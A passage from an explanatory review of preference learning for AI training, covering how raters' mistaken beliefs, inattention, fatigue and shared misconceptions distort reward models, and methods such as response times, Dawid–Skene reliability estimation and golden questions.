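The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, where raters who assumed it never did so trained a better agent than raters who assumed the correct rate. A smaller error also did not reliably beat a larger one. With 50% randomness, raters who assumed 10% did worse than raters who assumed none. So a team that made its raters' beliefs more accurate, but not exactly right, could get a worse policy, at least on this grid.

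The human study tested whether beliefs about ability affect preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before the comparisons, one group saw a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed their quality checks, and then evened out the groups at 46 each.

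People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group.

This is decent evidence that a single video can shift ratings, but weaker evidence about why. The analysis used only answers participants gave with extreme confidence. A crash video may also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. The group that had seen the crash gave answers with lower safety ratings, which fits a change in beliefs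 about the car but doesn't rule out a general fear of accidents. They didn't train a system on these preferences, so the study doesn't show whether better-informed raters would have led to a system that drives better.

In principle, bootstrapped return also covers this kind of mistake, because the beliefs about the future in the second axiom include a policy. A learner could estimate how much the rater minds a delay or a fall, discard the rater's guess about the car's skill, and use a simulator to find out how often the car falls. The last step requires an environment where the car can fall safely. Methods that act directly on learned advantages skip this step, so they keep the rater's guess.

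### Single replies and conversations

How much this matters for a language model depends on how much is left to happen after the text being rated. Two complete answers to the same prompt start from the same state, and if the exchange ends there, the rater has nothing left to forecast. All four models then make the same predictions as the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. *RLHS* deals with the separate question of what the user later does with the answer.

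Conversations are different, but the standard method treats them the same way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the training behind ChatGPT and similar assistants optimises each reply as if nothing came after it, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. They find no explanation for that choice in the original papers. They suggest that it makes sense if raters judge by regret, because the learned score is then already an estimate of the reply's advantage, including its effect on the rest of the conversation. Picking the reply with the highest score is then correct, and the code stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which is mainly about training raters to follow a chosen preference model, also notes that the main method for language models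 can be derived from either partial return or regret.

The regret reading justifies the standard method only if raters correctly predict how conversations will continue. Suppose one reply asks the user a clarifying question and another answers straight away. A rater who wrongly expects the question to be unhelpful gives that reply a lower rating, and the model learns to stop asking clarifying questions.

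Bootstrapped return can't fix this using ordinary comparison data. The score of a reply is its own reward plus V of the conversation it leads to. Two different replies always leave two different conversations, so V never cancels as it can when a robot reaches cell 2 by two routes. The learner could add 5 to a reply's reward and subtract 5 from the V that follows without changing any prediction. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that raters compare clips of every kind, including a three-turn excerpt with its own last two turns, where the ending is the same. To make that comparison, raters would have to judge what the first turn was worth apart from everything it led to.

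### Regret without the rater's beliefs

Recent work has applied regret to language models directly. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, begin from the same observation as this line of research, that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. Their method, RePO, defines the regret of a step o after the text q as

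V^π*(q) − Q^μ(q, o)

where π* is the best policy and μ is the model that wrote the text. Training then works much like direct preference optimisation (DPO), with an extra term for how far the rest of the text departs from what the best policy would write.

The formula uses the model that actually produced the continuation, whereas the belief-based model would use the one the rater imagines. The formula therefore can't represent a rater who mistakenly expects a sound proof to fail. The experiments didn't involve such raters either. GPT-5-mini scored complete replies for the general dataset, and a program checked final answers for the mathematics dataset.

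RePO clearly beat DPO on general tasks. With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 36.6%, compared with 23.9% for DPO. KTO, a method built on psychological findings about how people weigh losses, was much closer at 34.7%. KTO did better than RePO on the Arena-Hard benchmark at both model sizes, and it beat the main version of RePO on all five mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter model. In the mathematics runs, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, so its lead over DPO there is hard to interpret.

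In one test, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) from correct solutions and added training pairs that ranked the cut version below the full one. This raised DPO's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model, while RePO stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already has a built-in preference for finished reasoning. The test does not show whether human raters share that preference, or how often they would be wrong to.

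### Long tasks

Raters have the most to predict when an agent works for hours. Someone who checks in after the first hour sees little that is valuable in itself, so nearly all of their judgment is a forecast, and large forecasts slowed learning in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation. A team can remove most of the forecast by waiting until the task is finished to ask for a rating, but it then gets one judgment for hours of work and little indication of which steps deserve credit.

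Raters' beliefs about a system's ability probably matter more here than in the driving study. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters may form their expectations from earlier experience with similar systems. A programmer who remembers assistants that lost track of large changes may prefer a cautious patch to an ambitious redesign that the current model could complete. A model trained on enough such choices would learn to propose cautious patches.

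## Raters who do not look closely enough to see the difference

A rater who knows the subject and has the whole output on screen can still miss the difference that matters, because finding it takes more effort than the job seems to require. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked how 300 people read as they compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The text was blurred until participants moved a mouse over it. They rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject, so they could easily have missed an error in the last paragraph.

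Xing builds this limit into the choice formula, and then asks what a learner can still infer from comparisons.

### Close or hidden

Economists call their theory of such shortcuts rational inattention. It assumes that information costs effort, so people gather only as much as a decision seems to be worth. Someone buying a kettle might read two reviews but not two hundred. In the standard version, each unit of information has a fixed cost. A person who balances this cost against the benefit of choosing well follows a logistic formula, in which a higher cost makes real differences count for less. Xing uses a formula of the same shape:

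log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B, so zero means 50–50. Δ is the true difference in value, as the rater would judge it after considering everything relevant. β is the attention multiplier, which can vary between comparisons. η, the default term, is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its place on the screen or a familiar format. This formula follows exactly from the economic theory only under special conditions, and Xing treats it as an approximation.

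Suppose there is no default and raters pick A 52.5% of the time (log-odds of 0.1). Two nearly equal answers would produce this split if Δ is 0.1 and β is 1, but so would two very different answers if Δ is 10 and β is 0.01. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. An example of the first is two greetings that differ by a word, and an example of the second is two long programs, one of which leaks passwords in a rare case that few reviewers would check. The standard learner scores the answers in each pair 0.1 apart, so it treats the leak as a trivial flaw.

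### When no single score fits

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, and the log-odds for any pair must equal the difference between their scores. Around a loop of comparisons, these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Xing tests whether the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. Some set of scores fits the choices exactly if and only if they do.

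If raters pay equal attention to every pair, their choices pass the test, because a shared β only rescales the scores. Choices usually fail it when attention varies between pairs. But passing doesn't show that the scores are right. If raters consistently favour polished answers, each answer's polish adds a fixed amount to its score. The scores then fit the choices perfectly, and the policy learns to write polished answers whether or not they are good.

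Training continues even when the test fails, because the algorithm finds the scores that fit best. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A might be plain code that works, B neat code with a rare bug, and C messy code with the same bug. Raters can easily see neatness but not the bug, so they notice B's advantage over C much more readily than A's advantage over B or C.

Xing gives the log-odds as ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, they add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. When each pair is compared equally often, the fit removes this surplus by taking a third of it from each step. The log-odds for A over B become ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3, which puts B ahead. The fitted scores are about 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C.

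The reversal also occurs when ε is as large as 0.4. The last column comes from solving the fitting equations for that value.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Raters who pick the better answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority is right, yet a policy trained on these scores would prefer the neat code with the bug to the code that works.

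The result also depends on how often the team compares each pair. When ε is small, A would return to first place if the team compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Someone could get the ranking right from the three majorities without fitting any scores. But preference datasets often have only one label for each pair of answers, so there are no majorities.

### What more comparisons cannot reveal

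A better method of fitting the model would not solve the problem. Xing proves that any set of values and any attention multipliers can explain the same choices, because the defaults can make up the difference. If 60% of raters pick A, the log-odds are 0.41. It could be that A is better by 0.41 and β is 1, that A is better by 41 and β is 0.01, or that B is better by 5, β is 1, and there is a default of 5.41 in favour of A. With more labels, we could estimate the 60% more precisely, but we still couldn't rule out any of these explanations.

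If the team knows that there are no defaults, it can trust the direction of each majority, but not the size of the difference. This is a case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described for behaviour in general.

Low attention is also expensive when the team knows exactly how low it is. Suppose there are no defaults and one answer is better by δ, but the team doesn't know which. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong one at or below α, it needs at least

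n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. Halving attention therefore quadruples this minimum. For a 5% chance of error and a true difference of 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| Attention multiplier | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 324 |
| 0.05 | 1,296 |

No method can do better than these figures, and a simple one may do much worse. With a multiplier of 0.1, a majority vote would need about 1,100 labels, and with a multiplier of zero, no number of labels is enough.

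This affects how teams decide what to label next. In the standard model, a comparison is most informative when raters are evenly split, so it makes sense to collect more labels for those comparisons. In Xing's model, the information in each label is also proportional to β². Raters may be evenly split because nobody has noticed the difference between the two responses, and asking more people to glance at them would then give the learner almost no information.

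### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the loop test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The dataset contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then removed pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Giving each model a single score leaves 4.2% of the log-odds' total squared size unexplained. Chance alone produces some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one of every 20. The real votes therefore contain more cyclic structure than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and it was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

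Differing tastes can also produce cycles, so the cycles don't show that voters were inattentive. Three equal groups of voters could all read carefully and still rank the models differently, one A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, and the log-odds would add up to about 2.1 around the loop. Different prompts could have the same effect if one model is better at code and another at poetry. Xing acknowledges that the data combine many voters and prompts, and says only that the result is consistent with uneven attention.

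Differing tastes also distort the scores. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by the Borda rule, which orders them by how often they win comparisons. An answer that most people slightly prefer can therefore outrank one that a minority values far more, even if the second has the higher average value.

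The test could also miss the most worrying kind of inattention, where all voters overlook the same flaw, because their choices can then fit a single score perfectly.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Xing's formula assumes that a rater who looked closely enough would find a true difference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes none exists. Survey researchers call an answer a "non-attitude" when the person has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

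Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent repeated ratings as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four cases of confusion or careless reading, and one real preference that hadn't settled. These classifications depend heavily on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the answer. They also don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the team selected cases that were already inconsistent. In a broader comparison, the team examined 281 cases where one person had rated two requests that the researchers considered equally harmful. The two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of these cases.

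Carelessness might explain more of these inconsistencies than the classification suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and subject. But an attention check mainly catches people who aren't reading at all, so someone can pass it and still skim a difficult request.

Comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, and they didn't notice the swap in 91% of these. One person praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. This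 suggests that many of the participants weren't strongly committed to their choices. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, though, since people can forget which text they picked and still have had a good reason for picking it.

Wu also tested which labels matter most to a reward model. When the labels were reversed on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the model learned almost nothing. Reversing the labels on the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Raters who guess on close pairs would do less harm than reversing those labels, but if they all share the same default, the harm could be closer to that of reversal.

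### Tired or distressed raters

The same person may also judge differently after several hours of unpleasant work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such changes. They define a rater's state as mood, attention and control over emotions, and hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation, even when a more measured reply would be better.

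A modest change in raters' choices could affect training. For example, if strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply in those cases, an even split becomes 53–47 in that reply's favour. The fitted scores for the two replies then differ by 0.12. Policy optimisation multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

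Shared working conditions would make the problem harder to measure. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

These figures are all hypothetical, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no rater data. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Their audit would check whether preferences drift during a session or as raters see more distressing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. The most direct test needs records that AI companies keep private. Their planned pilot would instead measure comforting language in the outputs of three versions of an open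 model, Tulu 3 8B. It could show whether their measures work, but not whether raters' moods had affected the models.

In Xing's terms, fatigue would probably lower β, while a desire for comfort would change η. One can't distinguish these effects from a change in values using the labels, so the audit sensibly uses timestamps and work histories.

### What response times can and cannot tell

Xing recommends recording how long raters take. The evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

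A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, out of the one bit needed to settle a 50–50 question. It gave only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time gave 0.035. An extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as moving that bar one step closer to the target, but people may also look longer at the option they already favour. The effect of a given difference on choices varied sixfold between participants, which could reflect eyesight as well as attention.

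Xing concludes that response times could help separate pairs that differ only slightly from pairs whose difference is hidden. The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of its differences were hidden in the way a rare bug is. Slow choices meant only that the bars were nearly equal.

The usual theory of response times suggests that they would help with only part of the problem. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence at an average rate μ and decides when the total reaches a threshold a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

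log-odds = 2aμ

average time = a × tanh(aμ) / μ

Sawarni and colleagues set μ equal to the difference in value. But if a rater notices only part of that difference, μ should reflect only that part. A near-tie and a well-hidden flaw would then both have a low μ, and both would produce slow, evenly split choices.

Response times could still show when raters are rushing. With a threshold of 1 and a μ of 0.05, raters pick the better answer 52.5% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1 and a μ of 0.5, they are right just as often but decide 100 times faster. When raters split almost evenly and decide quickly, that is a sign they should slow down. An almost even split among slow raters could mean that the difference is small or that it is hard to find. But if raters quickly agree on a polished, wrong answer, the learner would infer a strong preference from their speed.

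The results for real text are discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used response times from 227 crowdworkers to estimate how strongly they preferred one AI answer to another. The times were not a useful signal, possibly because the workers also had to fill in other ratings and explain their choices. Agreement among the four people who rated each pair worked better, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. But agreement has the weakness Xing identified, since four people may split evenly over a hidden flaw as well as over a trivial difference.

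Sawarni and colleagues improved reward learning with response times, but they tested their method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task with images. They note that the time needed to take in a text may depend on the text. Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover the average preference of people with different tastes. Their method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, and a mix of careful and hasty raters would violate that assumption.

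### "Cannot judge" and closer attention

A simpler method is to let raters report whether two answers are about equally good or they cannot tell which is better. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. The rating scheme in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers "Tie" for equally good answers and a separate option, "Both bad / cannot judge". That second option combines two situations. If both answers are clearly wrong, the rater has judged them successfully, but a pair the rater cannot judge should go to someone with more time or expertise.

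This works only when raters realise they might be missing something. A reviewer who doesn't suspect a password leak will choose "Tie" in good faith. The option also gives hurried raters an easy way to skip difficult comparisons, so a team would need to follow up on these cases rather than discard them.

Making raters more attentive addresses the cause. It is worth spending money on because, by Xing's formula, doubling β for a difficult pair helps about as much as collecting four times as many labels. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which would encourage raters to read to the end. Teams could also give raters more time or highlight where two answers differ.

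Extra attention to selected pairs can make the fitted ranking worse if the learner doesn't account for it. Suppose A, B and C are again worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters pay equal attention to all three pairs. The log-odds are ε for A over B, 2ε for A over C and ε for B over C, and the fitted ranking is correct. If a team then raises attention fivefold for B and C alone, the surplus around the loop becomes ε + 5ε − 2ε = 4ε. Taking a third of it from each step leaves A over B at −ε/3, so the fit wrongly ranks B above A. The team should record which comparisons received extra help and give them their own β in the model.

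Those records would also allow a more direct test. A team could take a sample of evenly split pairs and have raters judge them both under normal conditions and with extra time and help. If the default stays the same, subtracting the first log-odds from the second removes it:

change in log-odds = (β₂ − β₁) × Δ

If raters split 52–48 between two answers, and the split becomes 80–20 when they get more time or help, they had missed a difference. If it stays at 52–48, the answers may be close, or the help may not have been enough to reveal the difference. More time does little for a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge the answers.

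## Estimating how much each rater knows

If only some raters can judge an answer, a team can try to identify them and give their choices more weight. The team gives each rater a number, or a small table of numbers, that describes how often they are right, and doesn't have to work out what anyone believes.

### Learning accuracy from agreement

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the standard method long predates RLHF. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. If a cautious rater says "tie" in 40% of cases where one answer is better, those ties appear in a different column from the cases where the rater picks the worse answer.

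At the start, nobody knows the true labels or the matrices. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains how the method estimates them in alternation:

1. Take the current estimates of the true labels, which can begin as majority votes, and count how often each rater gave each label.
2. Use the resulting matrices to calculate how likely each label is to be the true one, then return to step 1.

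The cycle ends when the estimates stop changing. In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks answer A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time pick answer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better at the outset, the odds in favour of A are now

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being better, although it lost the vote.

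The method can estimate accuracy without seeing a correct answer because accurate raters tend to agree. For two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ who choose between two options, the share of questions on which they agree, a, satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If every pair among three raters agrees 68% of the time, the left side is 0.36, so each 2p − 1 could be 0.6, which makes each accuracy 80%. But all three could also be −0.6, which makes each accuracy 20%. The method arrives at 80% because it starts from majority votes, so in effect it assumes that the majority is usually right. The formula also requires raters' errors to be independent given the true label, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists among the method's assumptions.

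### Reliability in reward learning

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) gave each rater a different β in the Bradley–Terry formula and assumed that the learner knew these values. They found that a less reliable rater can be more useful. Suppose A is better than B by either 1 or 5. A rater with a β of 4 picks A 98% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the learner can hardly tell the cases apart. A rater with a β of 0.5 picks A 62% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, which makes the cases easier to tell apart.

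In Barnett and colleagues' simulation, a learner chose which of 21 raters to ask as it estimated how much people value a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. The learner began with the most reliable raters to find out which restaurant was better, then moved to less reliable ones to find out by how much. This worked better than always asking the most reliable rater. They acknowledge that a real learner may not know each rater's β, and that their model leaves out systematic bias.

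*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* models β as a weighted sum of facts about the rater, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. It learns the weights together with the reward, so β need not be known in advance. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so the model fixes the weight of one fact at 1. This choice, not the data, determines which raters count as reliable and which as perverse.

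The researchers fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. People aged 55 to 64 had a β 0.28 higher than the baseline age group, and people somewhat familiar with language models also had a higher β. These differences may not reflect knowledge, because the model assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so a group with unusual tastes will look unreliable. In this application, β also depends only on the person, so a cardiologist gets the same β for heart medicine as for poetry.

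To test the model, the researchers generated up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and compared two rules for choosing among them. One rule chose the answer with the highest estimated reward, and a cautious rule chose the answer with the highest lower confidence limit. A separate reward model gave the cautious choices higher scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. With 60 candidates and the plain version of each rule, the scores were 281.9 and 276.2. Both rules used the same learned reward, so the comparison shows a benefit from caution but doesn't test whether letting β differ between raters helps.

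*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies Dawid and Skene's method directly to preference labels, with "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" as the possible true labels. It drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and gives more weight to the remaining ones when reliable raters agree on them. If the raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 vote.

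The baselines used majority labels with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two datasets are MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons.

| Dataset | Training method | Majority labels | Reliability-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% |
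| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% |

The method helped, but probably not mainly by finding the best raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. "Rater 3" could be many different people, yet for two of the three training methods the gains were at least as large as on MultiPref. The method also classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting, so part of the gain may come from discarding disputed pairs. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported low confidence raised DPO only to 36.1%, but a closer test would drop the same number of pairs as the method does, starting with the narrowest votes.

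While the language model trains, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole and Agarwal, 2026) learns a separate β for each worker along with the rewards, and reports that this works well despite spammers and people who deliberately answer wrongly.

### When raters share a mistake

Spammers are relatively easy to catch because they disagree with everyone else. Raters who share a misconception agree with one another.

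Suppose three raters judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Now suppose the questions are about colds, and each rater is right only 30% of the time because of a common belief that antibiotics cure colds. The majority is right 21.6% of the time. Adding raters lowers this further, to about 10% with nine.

A method that estimates raters' accuracy from how often they agree can't detect when most of them are usually wrong. Raters who are right 30% of the time agree with each other on 58% of questions, and so do raters who are right 70% of the time. If most raters are right 30% of the time, a method that starts from majority votes estimates their accuracy at 70% and lowers its estimate for anyone who disagrees with them.

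Most misconceptions affect only some questions, but they can still make an expert hard to identify. In the next table, three ordinary raters are each right 30% of the time on the affected questions and 80% of the time on the others. A fourth rater, an expert, is right 90% of the time on both. The estimates come from applying the agreement formula to all the questions together.

| Share of questions affected | Ordinary raters: real accuracy | Ordinary raters: estimate | Expert: real accuracy | Expert: estimate |
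|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% | 90% | 65% |

When the misconception affects a fifth of the questions, the expert looks no better than the others. When it affects two-fifths, the expert looks worse, and the method gives the most weight to the people who are wrong most often.

AI raters often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Kohli also tried combining the votes with Dawid and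 Skene's method and weighting the models by accuracy. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent panels, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. "Correct" here means the majority view of 100 people, so the models may have been right on some of the items counted as errors.

Choosing more accurate judges doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were each right 91–93% of the time. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones increased the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the original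 three.

*JABER* (2026) addresses this problem by considering two explanations for agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updating the probability of each as new judgments arrive. This is better than treating agreement as proof that the label is correct, but new judgments can distinguish the two explanations only if some come from judges without the bias.

### Reliability is not belief

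Even a correct reliability score can discard useful information in a rater's choices. The earlier rater gives unfamiliar claims a 25% chance of being true, and so picks the safe non-answer 73% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If half the claims are true, the rater picks the better answer 27% of the time when the claim is true and 73% when it is false, or 50% overall. A reliability method treats these choices as coin flips and ignores them. But a learner given the 25% figure could use the same choices to infer exactly how much the rater cares about truth.

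A reliability score indicates how far to trust a label but not what the rater believed, so the learner can't use it to predict what the rater would choose if they knew the facts. A single score per rater also misses changes in attention from one question to the next.

When raters want different things, reliability methods can also mistake minority preferences for errors. Suppose seven raters want short answers, three want detailed ones, and all ten judge perfectly by their own standards. The simplest version of Dawid and Skene's method, starting from majority votes, gives the seven an accuracy of 100% and the three 0%. It then counts their votes for the detailed answer as evidence that the short one is better.

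*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this kind of case under the name "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the learner doesn't observe. For example, some raters may have judged how helpful an answer was while others judged how harmful it was. The method learns a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of one, and a wide range can show that raters were applying different standards. In these examples the raters know what they want and the learner lacks information about them, whereas a rater with a misconception lacks information themselves.

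Neither approach can recover a preference from the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes, because there is none to recover.

### Questions with known answers

A team can avoid relying on agreement by including calibration questions, whose answers it already knows. They are often called golden questions.

The simplest use of these estimates is to catch careless raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who judges properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Comparing a rater's labels with an expert's works poorly when the choices are close. If attentive people and the expert would each pick answer A 60% of the time, an attentive rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked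 labels per rater to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence.

They suggest asking raters some questions twice instead, since attentive people should repeat their answers. This assumes that people's preferences are stable, but the repeated comparisons described earlier suggest they may not be. Asking twice also can't reveal a misconception, because someone who firmly believes that antibiotics cure colds will give the same wrong answer both times.

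In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 90 people each compared nine pairs of answers for safety. Two of the nine comparisons were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus. The golden questions looked like ordinary ones for half the participants and included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" for the other half.

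| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed | Accuracy on the other seven: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking questions separated the groups by 11 points instead of 7. The difference is in the expected direction, but both gaps are less than one question in seven.

Liu, Cai and colleagues' method for finding golden questions is less suited to detecting misconceptions. It picks the comparisons on which an existing reward model, trained on earlier raters' judgements, has the highest confidence. If those raters shared a mistake, the model may have high confidence in the wrong answer, and the test would then penalise raters who answer correctly. They suggest that experts could review the selected questions, which would help if the experts don't share the mistake.

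Golden questions whose answers are really known can distinguish accurate raters from those who share a misconception, which agreement between raters can't do. A test of ten questions about colds, with a pass mark of six, would fail 95% of raters who are right 30% of the time and pass 97% of those who are right 80% of the time. The team could then stop using the first group for medical questions. If it had no other raters, it could reverse their majority answer on two-option questions and be right 78.4% of the time, as long as new questions triggered the same misconception. It could also ask raters why they chose their answers, to get evidence about their beliefs as well as their accuracy.

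It is hard to know which questions to ask, because a team can test efficiently only for misconceptions it already suspects. If a misconception affects 2% of the work, a random set of 100 golden questions will include about two that test for it. A rater who is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest would have an overall accuracy of 79%, which looks normal.

Some work has no known answers to test raters against. Nobody can write an answer key for which of two condolence letters is kinder. Other questions have an answer that nobody has found yet, such as whether a large program contains a security flaw. A team can test raters on smaller programs with planted flaws, but a rater who finds all of those may still miss a subtler one. Sometimes the team learns the answer later, when an attacker exploits a flaw. It can then lower the scores of the raters who approved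 the program, but it may already have trained a model on their approval.

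## Giving raters the missing knowledge instead of modelling its absence

A team could try to give raters the missing knowledge before they judge, instead of estimating what they know. It could then use the standard method unchanged, because raters who know the facts choose according to real value.

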